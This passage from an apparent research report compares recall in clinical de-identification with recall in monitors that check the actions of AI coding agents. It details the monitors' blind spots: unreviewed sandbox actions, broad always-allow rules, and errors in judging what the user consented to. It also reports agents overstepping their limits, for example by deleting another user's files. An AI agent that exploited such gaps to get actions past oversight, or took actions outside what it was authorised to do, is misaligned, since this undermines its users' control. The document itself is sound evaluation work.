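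BERT is a much smaller language model than those behind today's chatbots. After training on 1,000 of the summaries, it had a recall of 99% on other summaries and 98% on the referral letters. After training on the letters instead, it had a recall of 99% on letters and 98% on summaries. In both cases, recall was only one percentage point lower on a different type of document from a hospital in another country.

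BERT's result shows that a change of format doesn't always cause a large drop in recall, but some models did worse. Qwen-7B, a larger model trained on the letters, had a recall of 90% on letters and 64% on summaries. Llama-8B's recall also fell from letters to summaries, from 97% to 85%.

The software used its American settings for both collections, so the Alberta letters had the same kinds of names, addresses and phone numbers as the Boston summaries. The test is therefore weak evidence of recall on real Alberta letters, where the identifiers would differ too.

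In a second experiment, Zambare and colleagues changed only the identifiers in the Boston summaries. The notes stayed in English, but the software now produced names, addresses, phone numbers and other details in the style of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers. BERT's recall fell from about 99% to between 75% and 83%. British, Australian and Canadian identifiers reduced its recall much less. Llama-70B, a far larger model that received instructions and an example instead of full training, kept a recall of 95% to 97% for all five language groups, although it removed more harmless text.

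The loss was easy to repair, at least with invented identifiers. When the researchers trained BERT on every variety, its recall was above 99% on each. When they left one variety at a time out of training and tested on it, recall on the five languages was between 98.1% and 99.7%. Training on several kinds of unfamiliar names seems to have made BERT depend more on the surrounding words, much as varied names helped NeuroNER in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. The improvement may be smaller at real hospitals, because the software has only a small stock of identifiers for some languages.

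Zambare and colleagues also compared recall on men's and women's names and found no clear disparity; the difference was usually less than five points. That is a rather loose standard, since a model could miss 5% of one group's names and 9% of the other's and still meet it.

### When the new labels mean something different

A score can also fall because two groups of annotators follow different rules. According to Heider and Meystre, the 2006 corpus counts only ages over 89 as identifiers, while the other three corpora they used count every age. The guidelines for their own corpus changed during annotation, so some streets and cities have separate labels and others share one. Moore and colleagues note that Philter's developers removed several kinds of items, including professions and younger ages, from the 2014 labels before scoring their program. This may be one reason Philter scored lower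 when Moore and colleagues restored those items.

The effect can be very large. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,381 notes from Stanford's hospitals, chosen to cover a wide range of patients and note types. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's large language model, label about 13,000 other Stanford notes, and trained a small model called DeBERTa v3 on those labels. They then tested it on their benchmark and on the 2014 corpus.

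They counted an identifier as found if the model's flag matched it closely enough, which required at least 80% of its characters. They also measured the share of tokens (here, often pieces of words) that the model found. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Category | Identifiers, Stanford | Identifiers, 2014 corpus | Tokens, Stanford | Tokens, 2014 corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
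| Dates | 94% (93–95) | 85% (84–86) | 99% | 95% |
| Doctors' names | 90% (88–92) | 85% (84–87) | 97% | 94% |
| Patients' names | 88% (85–90) | 79% (77–82) | 90% | 82% |
| ID numbers | 90% (86–94) | 64% (58–69) | 93% | 72% |
| Phone numbers | 85% (81–89) | 56% (52–60) | 95% | 81% |
| Hospitals | 79% (75–82) | 39% (37–42) | 88% | 73% |
| Other locations | 55% (49–61) | 26% (23–28) | 87% | 83% |
| Ages | 78% (74–83) | 1% (0–1) | 98% | 86% |
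| Web and email addresses | 67% (52–83) | 80% (28–100) | 86% | 100% |

The model flagged 86% of the age tokens in the 2014 corpus, but its measured recall on ages fell from 78% to 1%. It also flagged about two and a half times as many tokens as the annotators had marked as ages. It was evidently finding most of the ages but marking longer stretches of text, so the scorer rejected nearly all of its answers. Something similar probably happened with locations, because Posada and colleagues' labelling instructions treat a complete address as one item, while the 2014 corpus labels the street, city, state and postcode separately.

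The same study tested an older model that Stanford researchers had trained on radiology reports, where it found essentially all doctors' names. On the 2014 corpus, it found 23% of them when scored by identifier and 98% when scored by token. A reader of the processed notes would have seen very few of the names counted as missed under identifier scoring.

Changed labels can't explain every loss in the table. The share of tokens found also fell by 21 points for ID numbers, 15 for hospitals and 14 for phone numbers. The drops for ID numbers and phone numbers are surprising because these have a more regular form than most identifiers. Posada and colleagues conclude that dates, ID numbers and phone numbers transfer reliably. That fits their test on Stanford radiology reports, where the same model found 99% of phone numbers and 96% of ID numbers, but not their results on the 2014 corpus.

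The confidence intervals did not predict these losses. The interval for recall on hospital names in the Stanford notes runs from 75% to 82%, but recall on the 2014 corpus was 39%. The interval reflects how much recall might vary between samples of Stanford notes, and doesn't account for differences between those notes and notes from elsewhere.

Researchers can also mix scoring rules when they cite each other's results. Posada and colleagues describe the Florida result as a fall in F1 score from 0.96 to 0.86. This seems to combine the relaxed score at the home site with the strict score in Florida. Under the relaxed rule at both sites, the F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

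### Combining detectors that fail differently

If one detector loses recall on new text, another may catch what it misses. Moore and colleagues tested this by removing everything that either RoBERTa or the rule-based tool PyDeID flagged. Recall for all kinds of identifiers was between 88% and 99% on the six collections. On the Boston nursing notes, recall was 98%, but fewer than one in five flags was correct.

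Burkin built his toolkit on the same idea. It combines text patterns, a RoBERTa model trained on the 2014 corpus, and Gemma 4, a large language model that can run on a single graphics card inside a hospital. The toolkit removes whatever any of them flags. If one of them fails to run, it returns nothing, because otherwise a crash could be mistaken for a note with no identifiers.

On the half of the nursing notes that Burkin used for development, RoBERTa alone found 87.0% of the 844 identifiers, Gemma alone found 95.6%, and the two together found 98.7%. RoBERTa helped most with places, catching 19 of the 23 that Gemma missed. But precision fell from 88% with Gemma alone to 57% with both. About 11 identifiers were missed by both detectors, compared with about five expected if their errors had been unrelated.

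When Burkin showed the language model Gemma the identifiers it had flagged and asked which were real, Gemma rejected so many correct ones that recall dropped by about 25 points. Checking helped only when Gemma reviewed RoBERTa's flags and was not allowed to reject places or organisations.

Burkin then ran fixed versions of the toolkit on the other half of the nursing notes, which contained 889 identifiers. The version designed for recall missed 10, for a recall of 98.9%, and its precision was 54%. A version without RoBERTa found 96.5% with a precision of 83%. On the same notes, deid found 97.3%. It trailed the version designed for recall by a margin small enough to be chance.

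The toolkit's recall on discharge summaries was 95.3%. The Stanford/Penn de-identifier, a public model that Burkin used for comparison, found 96.1% of identifiers in the nursing notes, 99.7% in a set of synthetic search queries and only 73.8% in the discharge summaries. Most of the identifiers it missed in the discharge summaries were names that Burkin's software had inserted wherever the original hospital record had a blank of unknown type. Stanford/Penn found 41% of these names and more than 99% of the other identifiers. A hospital that had tested the model only on the synthetic queries would have had no reason to expect such low recall on discharge summaries.

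Burkin's results are less independent than the split into halves suggests, because he tested the toolkit on both reporting halves during development, including five times on the nursing notes. He says he changed no setting after seeing a final result. Both sets of notes come from one Boston hospital, so the results show that the toolkit works for new patients there, but not how well it would work at a different hospital.

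### Three causes of loss and their remedies

Recall falls at a new site because the vocabulary, the format or the definition of an identifier has changed. Each change needs a different fix, and trying the wrong fix can waste a lot of work.

New vocabulary, meaning names, places and abbreviations that are new to the program, caused most of BERT's trouble with identifiers from other languages. A hospital can often deal with this by giving the program lists of its own staff, wards and nearby towns, which doesn't require labelling any notes. In Burkin's tests, deid's list of local hospitals added 11 points of recall on the notes deid was built for. Naming local identifiers in the prompt can have a similar effect for a large language model. Training on more varied names also helps, and it protects people whose names aren't on any list.

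When the format is new, familiar identifiers appear in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a name in the middle of a nursing note instead of at the top of a record. A program that depended on the old layout needs examples of the new kind of note, and longer lists will do little for it. The Florida researchers needed only 233 examples. Some format problems are easier to fix. For example, better handling of missing spaces might have caught many of the ages that RoBERTa missed in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

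When the definition changes, more training notes with the old labels won't help, because the program is already doing what those labels taught it. Someone has to decide and list what should be removed at the new site, and the developers must then score the program against that list. Comparing recall by identifier with recall by token, as in the table above, is a quick way to check whether a loss of recall is real.

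Training on labelled local notes can address all of these causes, which is probably why it works reliably. Meldau and colleagues, for example, raised recall from 66% to 87% by adding UK adverse-event reports to their training data. But labelling is slow, and a hospital that knows which cause applies may not need to do it.

### What to expect from a monitor in a new organisation

These results suggest that a monitor's recall on one organisation's traffic is a poor guide to its recall on another's, which has to be measured separately. Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions came from its own employees' sessions. A hospital, a bank or a small business would use different tools and have different things to protect, and we can't tell from recall on Anthropic's sessions how much those differences matter.

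All of these causes have counterparts in agent monitoring. The vocabulary changes when a company's most important database has a name like "heron-2" that means nothing to an outsider. The format changes when an agent works through a web browser or a long script instead of single commands. The definition changes when one company lets agents delete old test servers without asking and another forbids it. This last change may matter most, because Anthropic found that its monitor's misses were mostly errors about what the user had agreed to. The company would have to tell the monitor what its agents may and may not do, since more examples from other companies wouldn't fix the problem.

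Monitors built on large language models may lose less recall than the classifiers in the older de-identification studies, because these monitors resemble Llama-70B more than BERT, and Llama-70B's recall barely changed between formats or languages. But Llama-70B removed too much harmless text in some of those tests, with a precision of about 70% on the Boston summaries. Users at a new company might turn off a monitor that blocked too many harmless actions.

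A local check needs examples of dangerous actions, and most organisations will have seen very few. With 20 examples, a monitor with a 5% miss rate would miss one on average, and a monitor with the 13.5% miss rate seen in Florida would miss 2.7, which is too small a difference to tell them apart with confidence. With 200 examples, the expected misses are 10 and 27, a clear difference.

An organisation could reach 200 by inserting invented dangerous actions into copies of its own harmless sessions, using its real server names and its own rules, much as Zambare and colleagues put invented identifiers into real notes. The invented actions would have to be realistic. The made-up names in the 2006 corpus cut deid's recall to 39%, and actions that are too obvious could just as easily make a weak monitor look good.

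## Audits of the reference labels: what the human annotators missed

Benchmarks measure a de-identification program's recall only on the identifiers that annotators labelled. If the annotators overlooked a name, the program's measured recall does not fall when it misses the name too, and removing the name counts as a false positive. The resulting error can be negligible or large, depending on how many identifiers the annotators missed and whether the program tends to miss the same ones.

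### How missing labels distort recall

Suppose some notes contain 100 identifiers and the annotators label 90 of them. If a program finds 81 of those 90, its measured recall is 90%. Its true recall also depends on how many of the 10 unlabelled identifiers it finds.

| Unlabelled identifiers found | Measured recall | True recall | Correct flags scored as false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 90% | 91% | 10 |
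| 9 of 10 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 2 of 10 | 90% | 83% | 2 |
| 0 of 10 | 90% | 81% | 0 |

Splitting the identifiers into labelled and unlabelled ones gives the general rule:

true recall = annotators' recall × measured recall + annotators' miss rate × recall on unlabelled items

Subtracting true recall from measured recall gives the bias:

measured recall − true recall = annotators' miss rate × (measured recall − recall on unlabelled items)

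Measured recall is accurate if the program finds the identifiers the annotators missed as often as the ones they labeled. If it finds the missed ones less often, measured recall is too high. This is more likely, because obscure abbreviations and misspelled names are hard for both people and software. But annotators also get tired, and a program may easily find a plain date that a person skipped at the end of a long note. Measured recall can then be slightly too low.

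Missing labels can also make the better of two programs look worse. A program that finds nine of ten unlabelled identifiers has the same measured recall as one that finds none, but those nine count as false positives, which lower its precision and F1 score.

### How much human readers miss

Neamatullah and colleagues compared what clinicians had marked in the Boston nursing notes with the final labels. They also worked out what two or three clinicians would catch together, counting an identifier as caught if any of them marked it.

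| Readers | Lowest recall | Mean recall | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 81% | 94% |
| Two | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| Three | 98% | 98% | 99% |

If the clinicians' misses had been independent, two clinicians together would have missed about 4% of identifiers (0.19 × 0.19) and three would have missed less than 1%. Two actually missed 6% and three missed 2%, so the clinicians tended to overlook the same identifiers.

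Even these figures are probably a little generous, because the final labels leave out any identifiers that the clinicians and the software all missed. The labels also favour deid, because an early version of it helped to produce them by finding identifiers that the clinicians had overlooked.

Neamatullah and colleagues asked 14 reviewers to search another 1,836 notes for identifiers that the software had missed, and offered a financial reward to whoever found the most. They estimated a recall of 94.3%, assuming that these notes had as many identifiers per word as the labelled ones. If the reviewers found only 81% of the remaining identifiers, as the average clinician might, the true recall would be about 93%. The correction is small because the software had missed few identifiers.

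*Assessing the difficulty and time cost of de-identification in clinical narratives* (2006) reports a higher average recall, 95.9%, for single reviewers of 262 notes. Those notes averaged 7.9 identifiers each, compared with 0.64 in the nursing notes. People may find it harder to stay alert when there is less to find. If so, reviewers of AI agents' actions, which are nearly all harmless, could miss many of the harmful ones.

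Agreement between annotators is a poor substitute for an audit because few words are identifiers, so two annotators can agree on almost every word and still disagree about many of the identifiers. In *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)* (2020), two annotators who worked on the same notes in turn agreed on more than 99.99% of words. In every 500 notes, the second annotator added an average of 39 identifier words that the first had missed and removed 21 that the first had wrongly marked.

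Why annotators miss identifiers matters as well as how many they miss, because the reason affects whether software will miss the same ones. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, had clinicians label 3,650 records from a UK hospital group twice. Every disagreement arose because one annotator hadn't noticed a word. Once somebody pointed it out, they always agreed on whether it was an identifier. Such oversights are fairly haphazard, so a program will probably catch many of the words an annotator missed, and the bias in its measured recall will probably be small.

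In *De-identifying Swedish clinical text*, by contrast, three annotators labelled 100 patient records under deliberately loose definitions, and their average agreement was an F1 score of only 0.65. When annotators miss a whole kind of identifier because nobody told them to look for it, a program that follows the same definitions will probably miss it too, and its measured recall can be far too high.

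### An audit at Texas Children's Hospital

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) found a large bias of this sort and described it in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*. The researchers, from Baylor College of Medicine and Texas Children's Hospital, took 100 notes from the hospital's cancer service. Three annotators marked 5,322 identifiers and settled questions by consensus.

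The study is mainly about local identifiers, such as the abbreviation "TCH" or a building called Mark Wallace Tower, which only people who know the hospital would recognise. The US Safe Harbor rule doesn't list hospitals or buildings, but its last category covers any other unique identifying characteristic. Such details can expose people. Palacios and colleagues cite a case in which a researcher used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to Washington State hospital records that contained no names or addresses.

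Palacios and colleagues tested eight large language models and two purpose-built programs, Stanford's TiDE and OpenMed PII. They first gave the language models basic instructions that listed the 18 legal categories of identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1 score, with a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 88.3%. DeepSeek V3.2 had a higher recall, 98.3%, but more than three times as many false positives. OpenMed PII found 80.1% of identifiers and TiDE found 75.9%.

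Dates and names made up 94% of the labels, and recall on some other categories was much lower. The table compares TiDE with the four language models that had the best F1 scores.

| Category | TiDE | Four best language models |
|---|---|---|
| Other unique IDs | 16% | 50–78% |
| Places | 65% | 69–99% |
| Phone numbers | 48% | about 97% on average |

"Other unique IDs" include pager codes and internal extensions, which often have no standard format. TiDE found every medical record number, but it was at a disadvantage in this test because Palacios and colleagues withheld the list of the patient's known identifiers that it normally receives. They did this to give every system the same input.

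TiDE did much better on 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, which a different group had labelled. It found 97.6% of identifiers without the list and 97.1% with it, so the missing list probably doesn't explain its poor result on the cancer notes. The labels for the neurology notes include almost no local identifiers. The notes may contain few of them, or the annotators may have left them unlabelled, in which case the 97.6% is too high.

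### When false positives turned out to be correct

With the basic instructions, Sonnet missed 211 labelled identifiers, 61 of them local. Palacios and colleagues then added four kinds of identifier to the instructions: staff names next to their qualifications, pager numbers, institutions and their abbreviations, and named buildings. Sonnet then found 48 of the 61 but also removed more harmless text. A third version added examples of what to leave alone, such as clock times and drug doses, and recovered some of the lost precision.

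The language models also removed 414 apparent identifiers that weren't in the reference labels. The scoring program counted these as false positives, but many looked genuine. They included operating-room codes such as "WC OR" as well as "TCH" itself. Palacios and colleagues picked the ten notes where the models and the labels differed most and showed a domain expert 49 of the disputed items in context, all of which the expert confirmed.

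The 49 items involved only 22 different terms. Palacios and colleagues labelled these terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. They then scored Sonnet again.

| Instructions | Recall, 100 notes, original labels | Recall, ten notes, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Legal categories only | 95.8% | 84.7% |
| Local identifiers added | 97.5% | 98.0% |
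| Examples of what to keep added | 96.9% | 98.1% |

With the basic instructions, Sonnet's recall on the ten notes was 97.2% when scored against the original labels, so the notes were not unusually hard by that measure. Correcting the labels lowered its measured recall by 12.5 points, raising its measured miss rate from about 3% to 15%.

The original annotators had labelled 87% of the identifiers in the corrected set. Putting this figure and the two recall figures into the formula for true recall implies that Sonnet found almost none of the 227 identifiers that the annotators had missed. The scoring rule may exaggerate this, because it counts an identifier as missed if the same text remains anywhere in the output. One leftover "TCH" could therefore count against other mentions that Sonnet removed. The overlap between Sonnet's misses and the annotators' is still striking, because Sonnet found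 222 of the 227 with the third version of the instructions.

The basic instructions also had the highest F1 score of the three versions on the 100 notes under the original labels, partly because those labels counted the other two versions' correct removals of local identifiers as errors.

Palacios and colleagues state three biases in their corrected labels:

- They chose notes with unusually many local identifiers, so the drop in recall would be smaller across all 100 notes.
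- They added only the 22 terms that the models had brought up, so the labels may still be incomplete.
- The added terms came from the models' own output, which gives those models some credit for finding them.

Across all 100 notes, Sonnet's recall with the basic instructions would be about 89% instead of 96% if all 414 disputed items were genuine and it missed every one. This is a rough limit on the effect, and recall could be lower still if the notes contain identifiers that no model flagged.

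The expert's decisions also rest on a broad reading of the law. The letters "TCH" reveal nothing new about a patient if everybody knows that the notes came from Texas Children's Hospital. But the original annotators had instructions to mark local identifiers such as "TCH", so they missed them by the study's definition.

### Is the problem the instructions or the model?

Palacios and colleagues argue that poor specification of what counts as an identifier limits de-identification more than the models' ability does. On this view, the models can already recognise a local identifier, and miss it only because nobody has told them that it counts as one. The 48 recovered misses support this. Fourteen more elaborate arrangements, in which models checked one another's work or voted, did not improve on the F1 score of one model with good instructions. This also supports the argument, because checking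 a note again doesn't help if the checker doesn't know what to look for.

The main difficulty for this argument is that 150 of Sonnet's 211 misses were ordinary identifiers, nearly all from categories that the basic instructions already listed. By that count, missing instructions explain at most 29% of the misses. But the count depends on the original labels, which omitted many local identifiers. If all 414 disputed items were genuine local identifiers that Sonnet missed, the share would rise to about 76%, so it is hard to tell how far the argument is right.

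Capability clearly matters too, since MiniMax M2.5 lost 14 points of recall when it received the instructions that helped Sonnet. The human annotators also complicate the argument, because they were trained in local identifiers and still missed the operating-room codes. Their training may not have covered those codes, or they may have seen the codes so often that they stopped noticing them. An informal look at the remaining false positives suggested that the annotators had also missed some ordinary dates, which people can recognise without special instructions.

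Palacios and colleagues wrote the extra instructions after studying Sonnet's errors on the same 100 notes, so the improvement may be smaller on new notes. A better test would be to write the instructions from one set of notes, have people at the hospital carefully label a fresh set, and run several models on it. It would count against the argument if models still missed many identifiers of the kinds the instructions named, or if their recall differed widely under the same instructions. The argument would be supported if nearly all the remaining misses were of kinds the instructions hadn't named.

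For agent monitors, the argument is consistent with Anthropic's finding that most misses were errors about what the user had agreed to. Better instructions could specify which deletions a company always allows, but not what one user meant by a vague request. A second check may also be more useful for monitors than for notes, because a monitor could get new information by asking the user, while everything relevant to a note is already on the page.

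### The withdrawn psychiatric notes

An audit like this requires the original text, which privacy rules often prevent outsiders from getting. Texas Children's Hospital can't share its notes. New researchers can no longer obtain the 1,000 psychiatric notes from the 2016 shared task either, so they can't check the labels behind its published scores.

The 2016 announcement, now hosted by n2c2, which distributes the shared-task records, described the notes as fully de-identified. It also called them the first mental health records released to researchers, who had to sign a data use agreement. On its later *Data Sets* page, n2c2 says it won't make the notes available outside the original task "because of IRB limitations". An IRB (institutional review board) reviews research involving people.

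The programme's explanation fits the privacy concerns that Heider and Meystre report, but neither source mentions a leak or an identifier that the annotators missed. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the labels were incomplete. A review board could have objected for other reasons, such as the sensitivity of psychiatric histories. Some stories can also identify a patient without containing a listed identifier. Neamatullah and colleagues give the example of a note saying that a tornado blew away the patient's trailer the night before Christmas, which a reader could look up in the news.

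### Dangerous actions that nobody noticed

Test sets for monitors can miss cases, as the Texas labels did. For example, Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions includes only those that an employee or a later check noticed. For a test set like this, the equivalent of the annotators' recall is the share of dangerous actions that anybody noticed. The table shows what this could mean for a monitor with a measured recall of 90%.

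| Share of dangerous actions noticed | True recall if the monitor catches 90% of the rest | If it catches 50% | If it catches none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 88% | 86% |
| 80% | 90% | 82% | 72% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 45% |

Monitors of AI agents have an advantage over de-identification programs because some of the harms agents cause are eventually discovered. A company will sooner or later notice that its customer database is gone and can trace the loss to an agent's command, whereas a patient may never learn that their name stayed in a research file. But an agent that copies data to the wrong place or leaves a password in a log may cause no visible trouble for months, so test sets probably under-represent harms like these.

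The monitor is also likely to miss some of the actions that people miss. A busy employee may approve a command because it looks harmless, and the monitor may allow it for the same reason. If the later check is a language model with similar instructions, it may miss the same actions as the monitor, much as Sonnet and the Texas annotators overlooked the same abbreviations. Reviewers may also fail to object to an action because it is familiar, such as an agent using an administrator account that everyone at their company shares.

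The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If a later check collects dangerous actions that an earlier version of the monitor allowed, the test set will contain unusually many hard cases, and the monitor's recall may be lower on it than in ordinary use.

A developer could copy the Texas method by asking people who know the company to review the monitor's apparent false positives again. This takes fairly little work, because the monitor has already flagged the actions to review, and it may turn up real dangers that the first reviewers dismissed. But it can't reveal dangers that every detector missed, and in Texas the four best language models shared about 20% of their misses. To find those dangers, people would have to read a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed. A developer could also roughly estimate how many dangers two detectors both missed by comparing what each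 one caught, provided their catches partly overlap and their misses are not too closely related.

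## What developers measured when they built action monitors

Three makers of coding agents have explained how they built and tested their monitors. Anthropic described auto mode, the monitor in Claude Code, in March 2026. OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, also calls its monitor Auto-review. Anthropic reports a miss rate on dangerous actions from real sessions, OpenAI reports recall on invented ones, and Cursor reports no recall figure.

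All three companies wanted to spare users from approving every step. Claude Code used to require approval before it ran a command or changed a file, and users approved 93% of the time. Many had probably stopped reading the prompts, and others turned them off. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned the prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who checks each action carefully.

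### Which actions reach the monitor

Most of a coding agent's actions never go to the monitor. In the March version of auto mode, Claude Code immediately runs tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, along with any command on the user's always-allow list. It also edits files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review those edits later. The monitor checks everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, changes to files outside the project, and handoffs of work to a second agent.

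Always-allow lists could leave a large gap in monitoring. A rule that allows any Python command allows nearly anything, since a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had rules like the Python one. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on, although Anthropic admits that its list of rules to ignore can't be complete.

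Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without review. Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond those limits. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

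Seven denials are 0.07% of all the actions but 1% of those the monitor reviewed. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's monitor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The percentage also depends on how many harmless actions each product lets through without review, so Cursor's monitor isn't necessarily four times as strict.

Recall figures also leave out whatever skips the monitor. The share of dangerous actions that reach the monitor at all is its coverage, and users are protected only to the extent of its end-to-end recall:

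end-to-end recall = coverage × recall on the dangerous actions the monitor sees

A monitor that checks 80% of dangerous actions and catches 90% of those it checks has an end-to-end recall of 72%. None of the three accounts reports what share of dangerous actions its monitor checks. If an agent ruins a file in a folder that Codex lets it edit, Auto-review never runs, so no test of Auto-review would count a miss. De-identification programs rarely have this problem, because they normally process every word of a note.

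### What the monitor reads

Auto mode's monitor reads the user's messages and the exact commands the agent proposes. In the March design, Claude Code removes everything else, including the agent's own comments and the output of earlier commands.

It removes the comments because an agent could persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes the output because web pages and files may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). Suppose a file tells the agent to send the company's passwords to an outside address. The monitor never reads the file, but it can still see that the agent is about to send passwords somewhere the user didn't mention. A separate program scans the output for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

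Anthropic also tested the monitor with other inputs on its set of real overeager actions. The monitor did worse when it also read the agent's comments and the command output. When it read only the commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, a monitor without the command output can't determine whether the agent looked the ID up or made it up. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, its monitor receives relevant command output and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning, and can run read-only checks. Cursor's monitor can open and search files, because the safety of a command that runs a script depends on what the script does. These monitors have more evidence, but an attacker also has more places to put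 text that they will read.

### Why the second stage misses more

Auto mode's monitor, which in March was Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in two stages. In the first, it gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to flag the action, without reasoning and under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Actions that aren't flagged run. When an action is flagged, the same model gets the same text again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Anthropic measured both the first stage and the full pipeline on three sets of actions.

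| Test set | Error measured | First stage | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only turn a block into an approval. It never sees an action that the first stage allowed, so it can't correct a miss, but it can add one:

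pipeline recall = first-stage recall × share of flagged dangerous actions that the second stage also blocks

The first stage flagged 93.4% of the overeager actions. The second stage then released about 11% of those, which lowered recall to 83%. It also released about 4% of the flagged thefts and 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had flagged. The language model in Burkin's de-identification toolkit lost recall in the same way, by about 25 points, when it reviewed its own flags.

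Whether the second stage is worth adding depends on how common dangerous actions are. If, for illustration, ten of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 800 wrongful blocks for each extra dangerous action it let through. A company with an irreplaceable database might still prefer to use only the first stage.

Wrongful blocks disrupt an agent's work less than they seem to, because a blocked agent usually finds another way to continue. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials. Codex also tells the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround, and interrupts it after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and Auto-review checks the retry too. When a Claude Code session reaches its limit on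 blocks, the user takes over the approvals. In the March version, the session ended if no user was available.

### Real mistakes and invented ones

The monitor in Claude Code missed 17% of the real overeager actions, a figure Anthropic calls "the honest number", but only 5.7% of the synthetic thefts, even though many of the thefts used obfuscation. The thefts all transferred data out, for example by sending sensitive data to an outside server or hiding a password in a web address. Users hardly ever ask for such transfers, so a monitor that recognised one had little else to check. Each overeager action, by contrast, looked like a plausible next step towards something the user wanted. To block it, the monitor had to recognise both that the action was dangerous and that the user hadn't agreed to it.

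OpenAI measured recall only on synthetic cases, because its internal traffic "undersamples the long tail of possibly dangerous scenarios". Auto-review, running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, denied 90.3% of the synthetic overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. This tests whether the monitor recognises harms its developers thought of, but doesn't measure how often it misses harms that Codex actually causes. The 90.3% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 83%, because the cases and labels differ.

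Auto-review's recall on prompt injection was 99.3%, but that figure covers only three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Trębacz and colleagues report in a footnote that recall was 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Including them therefore raised the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%, a factor of 14. The paper doesn't give the number of cases in each category, but if the added categories contained as many cases as the original three, recall on them was about 81%.

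The developers explain that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with its decisions. That may well be right, in which case the labels were wrong. But reconsidering labels only where they differ from the monitor's decisions tends to improve its score, unless someone reconsiders the labels on its successes as carefully.

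A third figure, 96.1% on the hard part of the MonitoringBench test, is more lenient because it counts a whole run of the agent as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it, even a harmless one. A monitor that wrongly rejected 1% of harmless actions would catch 18% of runs with 20 reviewed actions by accident.

OpenAI used real traffic to estimate how often Auto-review blocks acceptable requests. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved themselves. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that users approve commands without fully understanding them, so some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct denials, like the "false positives" in Texas that turned out to be genuine identifiers.

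Synthetic tests also depend on somebody imagining the right failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests hadn't captured. Those tests examined the model's own behaviour, not Auto-review, but people who invent test cases for a monitor can also fail to anticipate how it will go wrong.

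### When the monitor sees the danger but misjudges consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. Sometimes it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval of the new one. Its instructions already classed anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user said otherwise, and "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to reduce these misses but found no change that did more good than harm.

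Anthropic doesn't break these misses down by stage, but the misses suggest why careful reasoning lowered recall. A model looking for a reason to allow an action can often find one in a long conversation.

De-identification programs also misjudge context, but usually at an earlier step than the monitor does. The winner of the 2014 contest often missed a surname that stood alone, such as "ray", because it didn't recognise the word as a name. Better use of the surrounding words would correct that. The monitor's errors come after it has recognised the danger, when the surrounding words mislead it.

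The local abbreviations at Texas Children's Hospital are a closer match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could recognise "TCH" but often left it in the notes until somebody told it that hospital names counted as identifying information. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on monitors in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). They gave three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, with deliberately vague requests. In one, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the monitor allowed it.

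The researchers recorded every action and labelled it out of scope if it affected anything outside a list of permitted targets. They then sent the same actions to each product's monitor again, with and without a sentence stating the user's limits. One sentence allowed the deletion only of files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and to one component of the software.

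| Monitor | Out-of-scope actions | Missed, vague request | Missed, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, vague request | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
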